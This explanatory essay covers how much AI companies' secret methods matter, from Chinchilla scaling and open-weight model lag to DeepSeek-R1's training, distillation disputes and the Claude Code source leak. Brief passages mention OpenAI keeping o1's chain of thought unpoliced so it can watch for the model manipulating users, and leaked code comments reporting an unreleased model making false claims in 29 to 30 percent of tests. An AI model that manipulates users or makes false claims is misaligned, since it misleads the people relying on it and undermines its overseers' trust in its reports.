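DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling, named after the model that demonstrated it, is a rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. OpenAI researchers had advised in 2020 that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would build a model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind found that both should grow about tenfold. The two rules give similar results at the small scale where the OpenAI researchers tested theirs, but diverge at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's rule reduced the compute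 needed for the training runs of 2023 by a factor of 3.7, assuming developers had followed the older rule.

This history suggests that secrets matter little, though a study of known techniques can't detect unknown ones. The reconstructed gain is 3,360-fold, while Ho and colleagues' trend implies 22,000-fold. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, errors in the extrapolation, or methods that companies never published.

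A method that helps more at larger scale makes scores rise faster with compute, so its benefit shows up in the compute term of the 809-model estimate. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the slope β increased over time and found a slight rise, but not enough to rule out chance. But all 809 models date from after the transformer, and most from after Chinchilla, so the large contribution of compute already includes what those two methods made possible.

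Scale also matters for discovering new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that methods of this kind can show almost no benefit in small experiments, or even reduce performance. A university group that hears a rumour about a new technique may therefore be unable to tell whether it works, while a company with a large data centre can test it.

### Four months behind

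Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a more recent test because their developers have mostly lacked the leading American companies' private methods. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one.

Epoch scores models with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one number. For every day in that stretch, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. They redrew the test results at random many times, recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the draws. This rule is generous to open models. If the open model's own score has to be higher, the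 average lag is six months.

Under the stricter rule, for example, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out in April 2026. Its ECI was 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025 with 153.5. The lag then grew until another open model improved on Kimi K2.6.

A lag in months and a gap in capability can give different impressions. The average ECI gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On another combined index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, with both scoring 51. By then, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

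Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't release some of their strongest ones, and a model without public results can't enter the index. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because outsiders often run open models through hosting companies whose versions perform worse than the original.

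The lag is longer in individual fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists figures from autumn 2026 of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for a test in which models judge photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

A lag of four to seven months puts only a loose limit on how valuable the closed companies' secrets can be. Open developers often train on closed models' answers (distillation), which shortens the lag, but they also have less compute, which lengthens it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5, which had appeared less than six months earlier. Epoch puts Kimi K2.5's compute at 5.8 × 10^24 operations and has a speculative figure of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. If the GPT-5 figure is right, Moonshot got nearly the same result with about an eleventh of the compute.

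### How fast latecomers get cheaper

Catching up so quickly on a smaller budget would be impossible if methods improved only threefold a year. At a yearly rate g, the time until a developer can match an old result with a tenth of the compute is

t = ln 10 / ln g years

This comes to about two years at a rate of threefold a year, ten months at sixteenfold and under seven months at sixtyfold. The last two rates come from results MIRI published in December 2025, and they fit Kimi K2.5 much better than the usual estimates do.

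For each of 13 levels on a combined index of ten tests, the study listed the models that had reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The slope of each line gives the yearly saving in compute. The median saving is sixteenfold and the weighted average is sixtyfold. The study's overall estimate for the coming year was twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

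These figures are higher than other estimates for several reasons. Unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate, they include everything done to a model after the main training phase. They also include distillation, which the author regards as a legitimate part of catching up. A reasoning model can do well with less training because it uses more compute on every answer, and the calculation leaves out that extra compute. Newer models may also have been trained more on the tests.

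The estimate also depends on which model reaches each level first. That model often uses more compute than it needs, which exaggerates the progress made by the next one. Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the higher levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later, apparently with much less compute, though the field's methods had not improved that much in a week. In the comments under MIRI's full analysis, a critic argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When the author removed both, the estimate fell from 60-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated progress. Their forecasts for one particular level were still close, with the author predicting a 20-fold saving in compute within a year and the critic about 13-fold.

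Estimates from the cost of running models are much lower. *The Price of Progress* gets its threefold figure by removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22-fold from the same line of work, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. These estimates count the extra computing that reasoning models do for each answer, which MIRI's approach leaves out. But a developer that wants to copy a capability first has to train the model, so the relevant savings are those in training.

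These rates don't separate what latecomers discover themselves from what they learn from the leader. A follower at least knows that a result is possible, which saves it from exploring dead ends. Fast catch-up therefore doesn't prove that methods leak, though it does mean that a company's head start loses value quickly.

### Are there many secrets left?

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders think AI companies don't have "that much secret sauce". Buck guesses that access to one company's private information would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median answer from company employees he asked was similar. Buck and Anders rank algorithms and model design as historically the least important kind of inside knowledge they consider, behind safety practices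 and early knowledge of what new models can do.

Buck and Anders's main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind. They also give examples of secrets that did matter. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about Chinchilla scaling before DeepMind published it, so one of the two great efficiency gains of the period was for a while a secret at several companies. The method behind OpenAI's o1 stayed inside the company for about ten months. Buck and Anders suspect there are fewer such secrets now.

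The 2.5 months doesn't measure the commercial value of a company's methods, because Buck is asking what would help him make AI safer. He also hears a good deal from friends in the industry already. A competitor would want the details of data and training, which Buck doesn't need. According to a footnote in the paper, distillation makes open models look better than their developers' algorithms are.

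The gap may be widening. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months and an ECI gap of 7 points, rather than 8, for January 2023 to October 2025. The change is small, and the two estimates cover very different lengths of time.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a follower catches up with a leader can depend solely on how performance is measured. It compares a leader whose spending on compute grows exponentially with a follower whose spending stays constant, while both benefit from better chips and shared methods. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers, the follower's score must eventually converge with the leader's. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the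 time scores less than one percentage point higher than a model that is right 99 percent of the time, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes, which matters to somebody who wants a model to work alone for days.

In this argument, the follower has every method the leader has and still falls behind because it spends less. A widening gap therefore doesn't prove that the leader has secrets, and a leader with secrets may still have only a narrow lead because distillation can close the gap. The strongest evidence here for the Redwood view is the history up to 2023, when the largest known gains came from published work. Outsiders have little evidence about the training methods of 2025 and 2026 beyond the size of the gap.

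Buck and Anders expect their estimate to become outdated. Competition now forces companies to release new models soon after training them, which lets outsiders study the models. A company that gets well ahead, for instance because its AI systems speed up its research, would face less pressure to release and could keep its best models and methods for internal use. Far more progress would then also happen in two and a half months than does now.

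## OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and copying through model outputs

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores in mathematics, on 20 January 2025 and published the training method with it. OpenAI's researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denies. If DeepSeek worked the method out for itself, OpenAI could probably have delayed R1 only by keeping quiet about o1. Closer control over who used OpenAI's models might have delayed R1 if DeepSeek copied.

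### What OpenAI disclosed

Before it answers, o1 works through the problem in a text called a chain of thought. Outsiders already knew that language models do better when a user asks them to reason step by step. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison describes o1 as a specialised extension of this trick, which he traces to a May 2022 paper.

OpenAI's new step was to train a model to reason this way with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explains the method in a few sentences and then gives results. On the 2024 papers of AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent.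 Scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time for each answer. OpenAI published several example chains of thought and described how the model learns to break problems into steps, correct its mistakes and switch to another approach when one fails.

OpenAI didn't explain how it decided which attempts to reward, which problems it trained on or how much compute it used. It also hid the raw chain of thought from customers, who saw a summary written by a model. Its reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model's reasoning for signs that it was, for example, manipulating a user. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the company doesn't train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users, and it didn't want customers to see the resulting unpolished text.

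Rivals still learned from the announcement that the approach worked, that it kept working with more compute, and roughly what successful reasoning looked like. But the announcement left out details of the training, and outsiders spent the autumn guessing whether OpenAI graded every step of the reasoning or only the final answer, and whether the training used a search through many possible continuations, as chess programs do.

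### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek had already published R1's main algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. In November it put a preview of R1 on its website, and in December it released V3, whose base version became the starting point for R1.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues first describe an experimental model called R1-Zero. Its training starts from the base version of V3, which has only learned to continue text, and uses no worked examples of reasoning. A fixed prompt asks for the reasoning first and then the answer. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and simple rules score each one on whether its final result is correct and whether it follows the required layout, but not on its reasoning. A program compares mathematics results with the known solution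 and runs code against test cases.

GRPO then compares the answers to the same question with one another. If answer i receives the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers, all in the right layout, and two of them are correct. Counting only correctness, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

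| Correct answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four answers are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The method therefore needs a model that already solves some of the problems some of the time. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by making an answer more or less probable, and it subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from an earlier version.

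PPO, the older standard algorithm, uses a second model, usually about as large as the one in training, to estimate how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. It doesn't necessarily train models better. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning.

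R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in all. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent (71.0 in the first version of the paper), and reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. The chains of thought grew steadily longer during training. The model also began to check its work and try alternatives, although DeepSeek hadn't given it examples of either.

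R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, which annotators and V3 had produced by rewriting R1-Zero's reasoning. It then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a regularly revised survey, DeepSeek could safely introduce rewards based on human preferences only in the last stage, once the model reasoned reliably. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75 percent and o1 solved 80 percent.

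All this cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). A company with a strong base model could therefore add reasoning cheaply once it knew how. The method helped weaker models less. When DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, their AIME scores hardly improved, because the models mostly repeated themselves as their answers got longer.

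### Independent discovery or copying

Several other groups arrived at similar methods within months of the o1 announcement. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, published Tülu 3, whose training included reinforcement learning with rewards only for answers that a program could verify. Alibaba's Qwen team released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, the same month. Moonshot AI published its report on Kimi k1.5 in the same week as DeepSeek's paper. Like DeepSeek's model, Kimi k1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, without tree search or grading of individual steps. DeepSeek had tried both of these techniques and abandoned them, which suggests that it did not have OpenAI's method.

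Near-simultaneous discovery is easier to understand when the ingredients are public. Since 2022, for instance, researchers had been training models on reasoning the models themselves had produced, whenever it led to a correct answer. But these groups weren't fully independent of OpenAI, because they had learned from o1 that the approach was worth a large investment. By Buck and Anders's account, OpenAI had the method to itself for about ten months before the announcement and only about four months after it. The announcement doesn't explain all of that difference, since rivals also had better base models by the end of 2024.

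Media first reported in January 2025 that OpenAI's researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. OpenAI took the accusation to Congress in February 2026, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site. It told the House committee on China that people working for DeepSeek had found ways past its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

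DeepSeek answered the allegation during peer review at *Nature*, which published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in September 2025. The company told the referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In an appendix to the revised paper, Guo and colleagues write that they trained the base model, V3, on ordinary web pages and e-books and didn't intentionally add text generated by OpenAI's models. They concede that some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

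DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was available to anyone outside OpenAI. After about 10,000 steps it solved 22.3 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, while Alibaba's own finished version of the model solved 7.9 percent. This is good evidence that the method can work without examples from o1. It doesn't establish whether R1 itself was trained on o1's outputs, and the small model scored far below R1-Zero, which solved 78 percent of the problems.

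Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested it hadn't needed to. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said in the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which lets others check and improve the algorithms. But DeepSeek didn't publish the training data, and *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls for structured documentation of such data and independent audits.

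There is strong evidence that DeepSeek found its own training method. It had published GRPO before o1 appeared, o1's answers don't contain the rules OpenAI used to reward it, and others have obtained similar gains with DeepSeek's recipe. The source of R1's abilities is less certain. V3 may have learned partly from OpenAI models' answers on the web, and outsiders would need DeepSeek's data and records to find out whether the company also added such answers on purpose. DeepSeek could have discovered the method and still used a competitor's answers to improve the model it started from.

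### What distillation transfers

DeepSeek's paper also contains one of the clearest tests of how much a developer can gain by distillation. DeepSeek trained two copies of the same Alibaba base model, which has 32 billion weights. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. The other was trained only on 800,000 examples made with R1 and scored 72.6 percent. A distilled model with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9 percent, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3 percent in the same comparison.

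These results support OpenAI's commercial reason for hiding o1's reasoning. Hiding it didn't stop DeepSeek from building a comparable model, but it kept weaker developers from getting much of the benefit by simply imitating o1. They could get that benefit by imitating R1, because anyone can read its reasoning.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour but not the method behind it. A developer can't learn the reward rules or the settings of the training run from the 800,000 examples. Nobody could tell from them, for instance, that DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers at step 8,200, and that performance then jumped. The developer also doesn't get the infrastructure, which in DeepSeek's case includes programs that generate answers, check them and update the weights, scheduled to keep expensive chips busy. Guo and colleagues conclude that going beyond what existing models can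 do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because a strong model can also grade another model's attempts or write thousands of practice tasks. A company trying to catch up can use these grades and tasks in its own reinforcement learning. It must already know how to run that training, but the other company's model can do much of the preparation.

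### Anthropic's accusation against three laboratories

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic | Evidence Anthropic cites |
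|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would pass censorship | Request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, image recognition | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools | Request data, and timing that matched its product plans |

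Anthropic says it identified all three with high confidence, in some cases with confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It caught MiniMax while the collection was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

For comparison, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train its small models. Moonshot's exchanges total more than four times that number, MiniMax's about sixteen times, and DeepSeek's less than a fifth. However, not every exchange makes a useful training example, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how much any model improved. It summarises its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also gives no dates for DeepSeek's requests, so its evidence can't settle the argument about R1.

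Anthropic has a stake in how people read these figures. In the same post, it argues that distillation makes Chinese laboratories look more inventive than they are and American chip export controls look less effective. In July 2026 it again cited distillation in calling for tighter export controls, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

The post includes no response from the three companies. DeepSeek's statements to *Nature*'s referees came earlier and concerned OpenAI's models, not Claude. The Chinese government has rejected American claims about distillation and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses those claims as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

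Others question how unusual the practice is. In *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Elon Musk told a federal court in 2026 that distillation is "standard practice" among AI companies. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks it is probably an exaggeration to treat all unofficial Chinese accounts as part of systematic distillation, because students and professors use them too. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Moonshot lets anyone download that model, whereas Anthropic complains of fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Those terms matter because trade secret law generally lets people work out a method from a product they obtained lawfully.

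### Defences and what they cost

AI companies can show customers less, check more carefully who their customers are, and look for patterns of use that suggest somebody is collecting training data. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for these patterns and shares technical warning signs with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. It has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training material without making them worse for ordinary customers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic added a feature called "preserved thinking", which stops users from altering the history of a conversation.

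Account checks cannot control what a legitimate customer later does with the text. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also acquire records of other people's conversations, which makes the practice hard to stop altogether. Thorbecke thinks current technical defences are insufficient and a complete restriction is almost impossible.

The defences also affect people who aren't copying anything. A customer who sees only a summary of the reasoning will find it harder to see where an answer went wrong. Developers sometimes edit a conversation's history for good reasons, such as removing an error before the model continues. Stricter checks on education and security accounts affect some of the people most likely to examine a model critically. Anthropic also built hidden code into Claude Code, its programming tool, to track users' locations. It withdrew the code after critics called it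 an invasion of everyone's privacy, and the Chinese government warned that the tool was a serious threat.

Hidden reasoning makes a model harder for outside researchers to study. OpenAI's announcement of o1 says the company wanted to keep the model's chain of thought free of policy training so that it could monitor the model, but also describes teaching the model safety rules by building them into its chain of thought. The two may be compatible, but outsiders who see only summaries can't check how the model applies the rules or tell what the summaries leave out. Researchers could study R1's reasoning because it was open, and Sun told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have taken some inspiration from R1.

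### The response in Washington

In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models, singling out China, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about suspected distillation.

In the same month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the draft would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract results from American models. The government would then consider sanctions under a 1977 law on emergency economic powers, or put the offenders on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts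 American exports to them. A report by the House China committee went further, recommending that the Commerce Department treat extraction as industrial espionage. It also recommended referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the summer release of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 brought back the unresolved policy questions all at once. At one point Washington abruptly cut off all foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, from Anthropic's most capable models, but it soon reversed the decision. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it. The bill apparently hadn't passed by mid-November either, when Hansen (2026) still urged Congress in *The Case for Distillation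 Regulation in the AI Race* to adopt it. She argues that the law would give American companies more time to develop their models safely. It could do so only where a competitor depends on outputs, since penalties for extraction don't stop anyone from running reinforcement learning on their own model.

After a seven-month joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee reported on 20 November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. They recommended penalizing illicit extraction, sharing more information about threats and building American alternatives to the cheap Chinese models. R1 is a reason not to apply the finding to every Chinese advance, because DeepSeek published a method that others could try themselves.

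The investigation also casts doubt on how much the Entity List can achieve. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

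## The leak of Claude Code's source code

Makers of coding agents keep their models on their own servers, but the scaffold usually runs on the customer's computer. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of the scaffold in Claude Code, its coding agent. Rivals could see how it worked without distilling anything or hiring an Anthropic engineer. By the next morning thousands of copies were online, and a developer had used OpenAI's competing product to rewrite the program in another language.

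### How a scaffold works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file or run a program, so the scaffold has to do both.

Suppose a programmer types, "Invoices for customers in Japan show the wrong date. Fix it." The scaffold combines its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the project and the programmer's request into one long text, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool request in an agreed format, such as a search for "invoice_date" in the project's files. The scaffold checks whether its rules allow this. A search doesn't change anything, so most scaffolds run it without asking the programmer. The scaffold then adds the results to the text and sends all of it back, because the model retains nothing between calls.

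The model then requests to read one of the files and to change a line that uses the wrong time zone. An edit can do damage, so the scaffold may prompt the programmer for approval. After the edit, the model requests a test run, and if a test fails, it receives the error message and generates a proposed correction. Each result lengthens the text, but a model can process only a limited amount at once (its context window). When the text nears that limit, the scaffold shortens the older parts, for instance by having the model summarise them. The loop stops when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost.

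```
text = instructions + project_notes + task
repeat up to max_steps times:
    if length(text) is near the limit:
        text = compress(text)
    reply = model(text)
    text = text + reply
    if reply contains no tool request: stop
    if allowed(reply.request): result = run(reply.request)
    else: result = "permission refused"
    text = text + result
```

The loop comes from public research. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. An action goes to an outside program, and an observation is what comes back. Thoughts formally count as actions too, but they are text that changes nothing outside and stays in view for the model's next step. To answer factual questions, the model had three outside actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. The researchers did this without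 retraining the model, by showing it up to six worked examples.

ReAct answered 27.4 percent of one set of factual questions correctly, while the same model reasoning without Wikipedia answered 29.4 percent. ReAct did better at checking claims, with 60.9 percent correct against 56.3 percent. In a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, it beat systems trained for those tasks by 34 and 10 percentage points.

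Why ReAct worked is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains in tasks like the household game to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, rather than to the mixing of thought and action. That criticism concerns the prompting, and developers kept the loop. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven scaffolds, including Claude Code, and found a variation of ReAct in every one. The loop at the core of Claude Code had therefore been public for more than three years before the leak.

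### What Anthropic published by mistake

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry of software packages, in a compressed, hard-to-read form. Version 2.1.88 also contained a 59.8-megabyte source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program to the code its programmers wrote. The map pointed to an archive of about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. According to Trend Micro, a security company, the build software creates source maps by default, and Anthropic's packaging settings did not exclude them.

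Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that the release process had a few manual steps and that the team got one of them wrong, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

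The leaked files contained the orchestration code, which runs the loop and coordinates its parts. *Inside Claude Code* describes more than 40 tools with separate permission checks, and a main agent that can hand parts of a task to subagents. Long-term memory has three levels. A short index is always in the model's context, and it points to files of notes that the scaffold loads only when needed. Older transcripts are not loaded, but the agent can search them. To keep a conversation within the context window, the scaffold first cuts old tool results, then writes a structured summary, and finally compresses the whole conversation and restores the files and plans in use.

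Readers also found dozens of unreleased features. One of them, Kairos, would let the agent work in the background without waiting for a request, and tidy its memory while the user is away. Cherny said most such experiments never reach customers and Anthropic was undecided about Kairos, so the files were a less reliable guide to future products than some reports suggested. According to comments in the code, version 8 of an unreleased model made false claims 29 to 30 percent of the time in tests, up from 16.7 percent in version 4.

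The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model. Anyone who wanted to run the leaked scaffold still had to pay for access to Claude or supply another model.

Before the leak, much of the text that instructs the model could be read in the ordinary npm package, according to Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that outside developers had also reverse-engineered Claude Code, and that Anthropic had responded with a takedown notice.

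### A day of copies and takedowns

According to VentureBeat (2026), Chaofan Shou, an intern at the start-up Solayer Labs, had announced the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. New York time, with a link to the code. The post drew more than 30 million views. Within hours, developers had put copies on GitHub, the main website for sharing software, and thousands of people were analysing them. Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then it could not get the code back.

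The same day, Anthropic invoked the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Under this American law, a website avoids liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner complains about, and no court reviews the complaint first. GitHub then disabled about 8,100 repositories (project folders). Early reports, such as GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code*, described these as copies and adaptations of the leaked code.

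The takedown affected about 8,100 repositories, but Anthropic soon reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. (A fork is a user's own copy of a repository, which GitHub keeps linked to the original.) The corrected request excluded nearly 99 percent of the affected repositories. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) explains that many of these were legitimate forks of a public repository that Anthropic itself maintains for Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that the takedown had affected more repositories than it intended.

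GitHub has a rule against this kind of mistake. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* announced in 2014 that copyright owners would have to investigate and name each fork, because forks can differ greatly from the original. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), however, GitHub disabled this whole network because it contained more than 100 repositories and Anthropic had claimed that most of the forks infringed as much as the parent.

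The often repeated figure of 8,100 takedown notices is a count of repositories. A single notice can cover an entire network of repositories. By Jenkins's figures, GitHub received only 2,661 DMCA notices in all of 2025, and they affected 47,288 repositories.

Even the original takedown couldn't have reached every copy. News outlets reported more than 40,000 forks, though some of these may be forks of rewritten versions. People had also put the code on decentralised storage networks, where it is unclear whether a DMCA notice has any effect.

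Sigrid Jin, a South Korean developer, got around the takedowns another way, by using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to rebuild the core of Claude Code in the programming language Python. Jin did this overnight and published the result as Claw Code, according to Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*. The project gained 50,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, in two hours, according to *Anthropic omylem zveřejnil zdrojové kódy Claude Code, probíhá přepis do jiných jazyků*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz. It passed 100,000 within days, and a version in the language Rust followed. Jin said free credits from xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, had greatly helped with the rewrite.

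### Why a rewrite may be legal

American copyright law protects the way a programmer expresses something in code, but expressly excludes ideas, procedures, systems and methods of operation. Anthropic can use copyright to object if somebody copies the files that manage Claude Code's memory, but not if somebody reuses the idea of a short index that points to longer notes. Trade secret law covers methods, but only while they are secret.

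The clean-room method uses this distinction. One team studies a program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification alone. Even if the two programs resemble each other, the second team can't have copied the original code.

Jenkins points to *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 American decision. An Altai programmer had copied about 30 percent of a program from a competitor's code. When Altai found out, it had other programmers rewrite the program without access to that code, which took about six months. Altai had to pay damages for the first version, but the court found that the second did not infringe. The court set aside what copyright doesn't protect, such as general ideas and choices required for efficiency, and looked for copying only in what remained.

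The Claw Code project calls its program a clean-room work, but the program's history fits that description poorly. Engineer's Codex reports that Jin first copied the leaked repository and then had an AI tool port it. Nobody has described a second team, human or artificial, that worked only from a specification. A close translation of a program into another programming language can infringe copyright, just as a translation of a novel can. Jenkins thinks Claw Code is probably a derivative work, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. The project claims that independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in it, but no court has compared the two programs.

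Anthropic's copyright claim also has a weakness, because Claude reportedly wrote around 90 percent of Claude Code and American law doesn't accept a machine as an author. The US Copyright Office refuses protection where an AI system rather than a person determined the creative elements of a work. Anthropic might have to show which parts of the program its employees shaped, perhaps through instructions or later edits.

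Jin could also argue fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of a programming interface was fair use because it let programmers apply their existing skills to a new platform. Jenkins doubts that the ruling would help Jin much, since Claw Code may copy more than it needs and compete directly with Anthropic's subscriptions.

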